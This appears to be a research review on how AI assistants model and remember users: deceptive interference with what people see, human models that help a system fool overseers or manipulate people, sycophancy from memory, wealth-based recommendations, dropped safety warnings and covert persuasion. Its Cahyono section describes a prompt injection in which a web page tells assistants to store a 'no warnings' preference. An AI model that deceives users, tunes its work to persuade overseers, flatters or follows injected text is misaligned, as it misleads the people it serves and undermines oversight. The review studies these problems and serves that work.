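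| Reason to interfere | Assumption about the person | What removes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on something only the assistant knows | They choose as well as they can from what they see | The assistant can tell them directly |
| To learn what they prefer | They choose what is best for them now, without trying to inform the assistant | They can tell the assistant directly |
| To make a decision easier | They make more mistakes when options are close in value | They choose reliably |

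The list of software versions in the first section is an example of the first reason, and the short summary that leads to fewer mistakes than the full manual is an example of the third. The second reason can lead an assistant to show someone something false. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers, both designed for ordinary processors. They care a little about the brand of processor, but much more about whether a computer is designed for ordinary processors or graphics processors. The assistant will later have to choose between those two designs for them. If it makes one of the present computers look as if it were designed for graphics processors, the assistant can learn from the person's choice which design they prefer.

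Without any interference, the person could have revealed this through a code, such as picking the first computer if they prefer graphics processors, but nobody would naturally choose that way. Asking would be simpler, although Emmons and colleagues point out that repeated questions become a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make.

They avoid calling this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. That defence is weak for ordinary users, who seldom know the policy. A user who takes the false description literally will believe something untrue, even though the assistant is trying to help them.

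If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, Emmons and colleagues prove that it can always achieve the best joint result without interfering with what the person observes, as long as the person also acts optimally. In one example, an assistant installs software on a computer that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, they should not run it, and they get 0. If the assistant turns on logging, they run the experiment only after a successful installation and get 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares the person's aim therefore turns on logging, even though the log reveals its own failures. Earlier research found that training on human approval can instead reward a system for hiding error messages.

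Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. A product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first number of each product, and the assistant sees the second number of some of them. The assistant can hide products that it expects to be poor. If it sees the second number of two products, the average values in two extreme cases work out as follows:

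| How the person chooses | Nothing hidden | One product hidden | Four products hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Always the best-looking product | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.21 |

The assistant should leave only one product for a person who chooses at random, but hide only the least promising one from a person who chooses carefully. If it wrongly thinks a careful person is choosing at random, it takes the decision away from them and gets them a worse product. It therefore needs to know how reliably someone chooses before it can safely simplify their options. The simulation had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often real people would benefit.

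### Should advanced AI have models of people at all?

Some researchers see a more basic danger in giving AI systems any detailed knowledge of people. A human model is any representation inside an AI system that predicts what people want, approve of or do. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more practical work on safe advanced AI that has no such models. They distinguish how people judge results, which a human model captures, from what people would want after reflection. The two can differ, for example when people approve of something because it looks good.

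The main concern is that a system's knowledge of people makes its work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network, and experts examine the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows a lot about transport but little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what experts find convincing, the design may look good only because the system made it convincing.

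Suppose 10% of possible designs are good and experts approve 90% of these. If they also approve 5% of bad designs, an approved design has a 67% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of people raises the approval rate for bad designs to 50%, that chance falls to 17%, even though the experts are no worse at their job.

Leaving out the human model doesn't remove this problem entirely. If developers keep adjusting a system until they like its designs, the system may still end up fooling them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this, but expect the effect to be weaker because it operates less often and from outside the system. Developers can also use tests that depend less on human opinion, such as simulating how long passengers would wait.

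A programming error could also reverse the sign of a system's objective. A puzzle-solving system might then only avoid solving puzzles, but a system built to promote what people value might work against it. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that the worst outcomes are more likely when a system contains information about human values. But ignorance of those values is dangerous too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a system can cause unlimited harm by sacrificing something its objective leaves out. Giving a system a model of people might prevent many such omissions but make the rarest errors worse.

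Knowledge of people also makes manipulation easier. A system with a good psychological model of people can predict which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react if it hides something. But the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that avoiding human models would mean giving up much of the benefit of human oversight. Shah thinks safety could greatly increase if people judged how a system reasons as well as its results, but a system judged this way is likely to learn about those people in order to satisfy them.

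The strength of this reply depends on how well oversight works. Garrabrant, who is more pessimistic about it, thinks overseers may one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether a system that constantly thinks about people is helping or manipulating them. Shah agrees that this is harder, but expects oversight to be good enough. Shah also doubts that a system far more capable than people would stay ignorant of them, since a system that sought more resources would have a reason to learn about the humans around it.

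Someone who wants to control a system that cares about human values could also threaten to harm what people value unless it obeys. They would have no such reason to threaten people if the system's only goal were to solve puzzles, but they could still threaten to destroy its puzzles. Removing the human model therefore changes what a threat would target without making the system immune. Kumar and Garrabrant trace this risk to inadequate security, which developers could improve directly.

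Kumar and Garrabrant's last major concern is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such simulated minds "mind crime." This concern depends heavily on how detailed the model is. A model that is just a number for how reliably someone chooses, or a probability that they want salad, seems extremely unlikely to suffer. They also think that human models could produce unwanted agents within a system, but they expect the extra risk to be small.

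Building AI systems without models of people would be difficult. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them, and designing a transport network requires some knowledge of its passengers. It is also unclear how a system that only proves theorems would bring about a future that people want. Someone would have to turn vague human wishes into exact tasks, and those specifications usually leave out something important. Systems with models of people may also perform better than systems without them.

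Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well if modelling them is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. But a narrow assistant has an option in between. A kitchen assistant, for example, can know exactly whether someone wants salad and nothing else about them.

### What remains of the proposal?

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to form models of people than one trained in a virtual world. Today's leading AI systems learn from vast amounts of human text, so it is too late to keep general knowledge of people out of them. But developers can still build separate systems for narrow technical work, like programs that learn Go by playing against themselves. Shah also favours steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, where knowledge of people matters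 more.

For general assistants, a more modest version of the proposal is to limit what they learn about each user. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They asked 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to 32 fictional users. Within each category, the request and the 200 options were the same for every user. Depending on the test, a model could see a user's profile, some of their email or nothing about them.

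Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. With access to user profiles, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more for wealthy users than for poorer ones, and insurance that cost $284 more per month. Such a gap isn't necessarily harmful, since wealthy users may prefer better flights, but some of it remained even when users asked for the cheapest flight. For these requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was about $20.

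A shop can therefore charge everyone the same price for each flight while a user's own agent leads them to spend more. New York's ban, as Smalley describes it, covers charging different prices for the same product, which the shop isn't doing here.

The models could work out a user's wealth from a few emails. This table shows the gap in flight prices between wealthy and poorer users:

| What the model could read | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
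|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines only | About $0 | About $0 |
| Two emails | $248 | $175 |
| The full inbox | $59 | $91 |

The models' general knowledge of what rich people buy had little effect until they learned something about the particular user. Withholding information about an individual can therefore still protect them, even from a model that knows a lot about people in general. But limiting how much the model can read about them can make things worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two about money in 97% of trials. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that when the model could read the whole inbox, the other emails diluted this information.

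The kind of information the models had mattered more than the amount. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked financial information in the profile, flight-price gaps of $92 to $198 fell to between −$1 and $17. Blocking employment, health or other information usually left most of the gap. Sometimes it widened the gap, by up to 40% for insurance, perhaps because the models then relied more on the remaining financial information.

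These experiments measured only the models' behavior. If a model recommends more expensive flights after it reads about someone's investments, its internal state must carry some information related to their wealth. But the results don't show whether the model has a single representation of the user that a developer could find and remove. To test that, researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a user's wealth from the model's internal signals, then alter those signals and see whether the recommendations change. The Overcooked agent that Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained did carry information about its partner's skill in its internal state, but it was far simpler than a language model. If a model represents wealth in several overlapping ways, removing one of them may not be enough.

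A model can also have information about users without acting on it much. GPT-5-nano looked up users' financial details, but the flights it recommended differed by only $13. This suggests that developers could train assistants to disregard information irrelevant to a request, although Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test a way to do so. They found that users could protect themselves by setting an exact price limit, which nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed one. They suspect that a model may interpret "cheapest" according to what the user seems able to afford, and that a dollar limit leaves less room for this.

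## What happens when today's assistants remember more about their users?

Many assistants now remember what they learn about someone in later conversations. The language model usually stays the same. A separate program extracts facts from a conversation, stores them, and later adds some of them to the text the model reads before answering. The program may lose something important or retrieve facts irrelevant to the question. The model may also misuse a correct, relevant fact.

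Much of the research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice.

### Advice for people who are in the wrong

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded two weeks of everyday conversations between 38 US students and GPT 4.1 Mini. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

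The models saw either no information about the student, the student's conversations, or a short profile extracted from those conversations. The last two columns show the change in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
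| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile contains nothing about the student that isn't in the conversations, so the information alone can't explain why the profile had a much larger effect on three of the models. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused part of the increase. In the two models that Jain and colleagues checked, how well the model understood the student's personality made no significant difference.

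Information about the student did affect how these two models explained political issues, but the explanations moved closer to the student's views only if the model could infer those views from the conversations. When the model inferred those views very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

### What a memory leaves out

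Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared memory systems directly with plain chat history. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They measured how often a model that was right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2 with three commercial memory systems:

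| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The moral questions came from a set of dilemmas on which people largely agree. Memory had similar effects on the other four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, switched to the wrong moral answer 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0.

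To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues varied the content and the way they presented it to the model. The table shows sycophancy on the moral questions:

| Content | As a conversation | With a minimal prompt | With the memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 20.0% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Both the extraction and the presentation matter. Even the full conversation misled the model almost four times as often when it came with the prompt for memories. Something similar may have happened with the profiles in Jain and colleagues' study.

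What the extraction drops seems to matter more than how much it shortens the conversation. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the memories with summaries of various lengths, sycophancy on the moral questions fell to 57% of its previous level on average, and shorter summaries weren't consistently worse. Mem0 stores mostly what the user said, so it can keep a misconception and lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, sycophancy was 43.7% if the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% if it had challenged it, but only 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction. With Zep, which seems to retain more of the assistant's side, sycophancy was 24.8% if the assistant had supported the misconception and 15.7% if it had challenged it.

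Bensal and colleagues tested three fixes for Mem0, and also checked how well the model could still answer questions about long past conversations:

| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct answers about past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extracts from the assistant's replies too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
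| Summaries of both sides instead of extracted memories | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Much of the extra sycophancy is therefore avoidable without reducing recall. But the best two fixes aren't ready for general use. The second often recorded the assistant's correction as part of the user's own opinion, and the third can't reconcile a new summary with older ones that contradict it.

### Memories that have nothing to do with the question

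*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants use personal information where they shouldn't. Its 1,700 items draw on long conversations with 20 users. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, and the answer shouldn't mention food. Other items test whether the model accepts false statements or repeats itself across different questions.

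They tested six models. Adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26% and 61%. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, where higher scores are better. The last column comes from a separate test, called LoCoMo, of how well the model recalls past conversations:

| Memory system | Overall | Unrelated questions | False statements | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 99.9 | 81.0 | – |
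| Simple retrieval | 56.0 | 77.6 | 38.6 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 42.7 | 39.2 | 77.9 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to models with memory, because a model without memories can't bring up an irrelevant one. But a model with memories doesn't have to accept more false statements, and simple retrieval increased this error about as much as the more elaborate systems did.

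Memory systems retrieved something even when the question was unrelated to the user's history. Adjusted for length, the models' attention weights were more than twice as high for the memories as for the question. This fits the idea that irrelevant memories distract the model, but attention weights alone can't prove it.

Filtering memories by topic doesn't fully solve the problem. If a keen cook asks which knives airlines allow in hand luggage, their favourite recipes would look relevant but wouldn't help. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing the retrieved memories. Some raised the over-personalisation score by up to 20% but lowered recall by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved recall raised the score by at most 6.7%.

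Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated relevant from irrelevant information more cleanly. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to make a model agree with a particular invented user. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, so agreeing with a valid claim didn't count against the model. The table shows the average change across 14 models:

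| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A profile of this user | +7.0 |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |
| Long conversations containing personal details | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A profile of this user, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |

Sycophancy increased most when the profile matched the person the message was about. Neither the presence of a profile nor the length of the text explains this increase, making it the clearest evidence that correct personal information can itself increase sycophancy. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

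Irrelevant text can be harmful, though. In Jain and colleagues' study, unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. The two studies used different models and filler text, so the effect of irrelevant context probably depends on both.

### Does training reward agreement?

A common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human judgments, and people prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three datasets of such judgments. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment.

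Some of this preference for agreeable answers is reasonable, because the user is often right. But when users made invalid moral claims, people in Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference therefore seems to depend a lot on who judges the answers and what researchers ask them to judge.

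Developers also use AI models as judges during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, once with rules that emphasised each value and once with rules that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rules emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions.

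A model's training is the same with and without a profile, so training alone can't explain why adding a profile changes the model's answers. Differences in training may explain why profiles affect some models so much more than others, but none of these experiments varied both the training and the profile.

### When a preference removes a warning

Suppose someone with a portable generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer includes a warning never to run it in the garage, because it produces carbon monoxide. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens to such warnings when the assistant remembers that the user likes short answers.

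The test has 100 everyday questions about subjects such as health, money and safety. In every version, the model's memory includes the facts that create the risk, such as the attached garage. In one version it also includes the line "Prefers short, simple answers". In another, the user has earlier asked the assistant to summarise a web page containing a hidden agenda: a visible line addressed to AI assistants, which tells them to remember that the user wants very short answers without warnings. The table shows how many answers left out at least one critical point:

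| Model | Relevant facts only | With a preference for short answers | After reading the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 5% |

With the stated preference, 78–96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the web page's instruction, and GPT-6 Luna never saved the part about warnings. Assistants can therefore avoid that problem.

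The stated preference is harder to deal with because the user really has it and the memory records it correctly. The harm comes from how the model applies it, and most of that harm is associated with shorter answers. Across various descriptions of the user, answers were 14 points more likely to miss something critical, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. A short answer can still include the critical advice. Given the stated preference, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and still said to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house and garage.

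A description of the user's temperament can have a similar effect without any request for brevity. When memories described the user as easily overwhelmed by details and "not good with numbers", DeepSeek missed critical points in 18% of answers, compared with 6% when the extra memories were irrelevant. Gemini missed them in 38% and 28% of answers, respectively. Its rate was only 16% with no extra memories, so irrelevant ones seem to have hurt it too.

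Models also made more choices on the user's behalf. Some answers depended on the user's priorities, as in choosing between two kinds of life insurance. When models knew only the relevant facts, they almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. When they also knew that the user preferred short answers, Gemini picked one without explaining the trade-off 38% of the time, and DeepSeek 33%.

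Cahyono tested two fixes in a harder case, where the memory described an anxious user who likes short answers and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. One was an instruction to keep critical information and disclose any omissions. The other had the model list what the user must know first, without seeing their profile, and then write a simple answer that included those points.

| Model | No fix | Instruction | List first, then simplify |
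|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

With either fix, at most 8% of answers left out something critical without disclosing it. But the instruction mostly led the models to disclose gaps, while the list led them to fill more of them.

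The experiment doesn't show that people came to harm. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and the only human reviewer wasn't an expert in the subjects. When another model played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans about equally often in nearly every version, perhaps because it already had the information in the missing warnings, which real users may lack.

### Do personal facts make an argument more persuasive?

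An assistant that has detailed information about someone might also use it to change their mind. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them.

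That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it can't show what the information added. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, but the *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%), which is no longer statistically significant.

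*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 people in the UK and 19 models. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring messages with personal information, including people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to give facts and evidence helped far more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

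The results of the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, so their result is compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. The bigger study could detect a small effect, and it found one.

There is also good reason to expect a small effect, because knowing something about a person helps a model persuade them only if different arguments work best on different people. If the same evidence convinces nearly everyone, the model gains little from knowing who it is talking to.

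Other kinds of information may work better. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched people's psychological profiles. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Studies also measure different outcomes, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates how persuasive a message seems from how far it changes someone's view.

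Everyday use gives an assistant fewer chances to persuade than an experiment does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people an assistant to use for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistants quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, 40% of the people with these assistants never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The study didn't vary how much the assistant knew about people, but it shows that weeks of familiarity don't make up for having few chances to persuade.

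### Which facts improve the answers?

The clearest benefit of memory is that an assistant can answer questions about earlier conversations. In Hu and colleagues' recall test, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.9 with MemOS and 48.7 with simple retrieval. Scores depend heavily on the test, however. Mem0 scored only 6.1 on Hu and colleagues' test, but 73.6% on Bensal and colleagues' multiple-choice version.

Memory can also correct a model. Bensal and colleagues found that when the user had been right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, memories led the model to the correct answer in 38–43% of science and medicine cases. The full conversation did so in 40%, and it was less likely than memories to mislead the model when the user was wrong. On the moral questions, memories corrected the model up to 87% of the time and the full conversation 72%, but the difference is uncertain because GPT-5.2 gets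 only about ten of these 200 questions wrong without help.

People don't necessarily find a personalised assistant more useful. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI model about relationships on five consecutive days. Depending on the condition, the model knew nothing from outside the session, remembered earlier sessions, or had a summary of a detailed survey about the person. How useful people found the model and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study in which people preferred models trained on users' preferences to models without personalisation, so the method of personalisation may matter.

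Most of the facts that helped were ones that change the correct answer. An attached garage changes the safety advice, and the date of an earlier appointment is the answer when the user asks for it. Cahyono didn't test the models without the facts about each user's situation, so we can't say how much they improved the answers. With only those facts in memory, though, the models included every critical point at least 84% of the time. Preferences can also help when they determine the result, such as a preference for non-dairy milk in an omelette.

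Knowing the user's profession, by contrast, didn't make answers more complete, even when it was relevant to the question. Descriptions of users as anxious or bad with numbers made several models leave out more, and a stored misconception made models less accurate. A preference for short answers is useful for deciding how to word an answer, but the models also used it to decide what the person needed to know. An assistant can make this less likely by working out the essential content from the question and the relevant facts before it looks at the rest of the profile.
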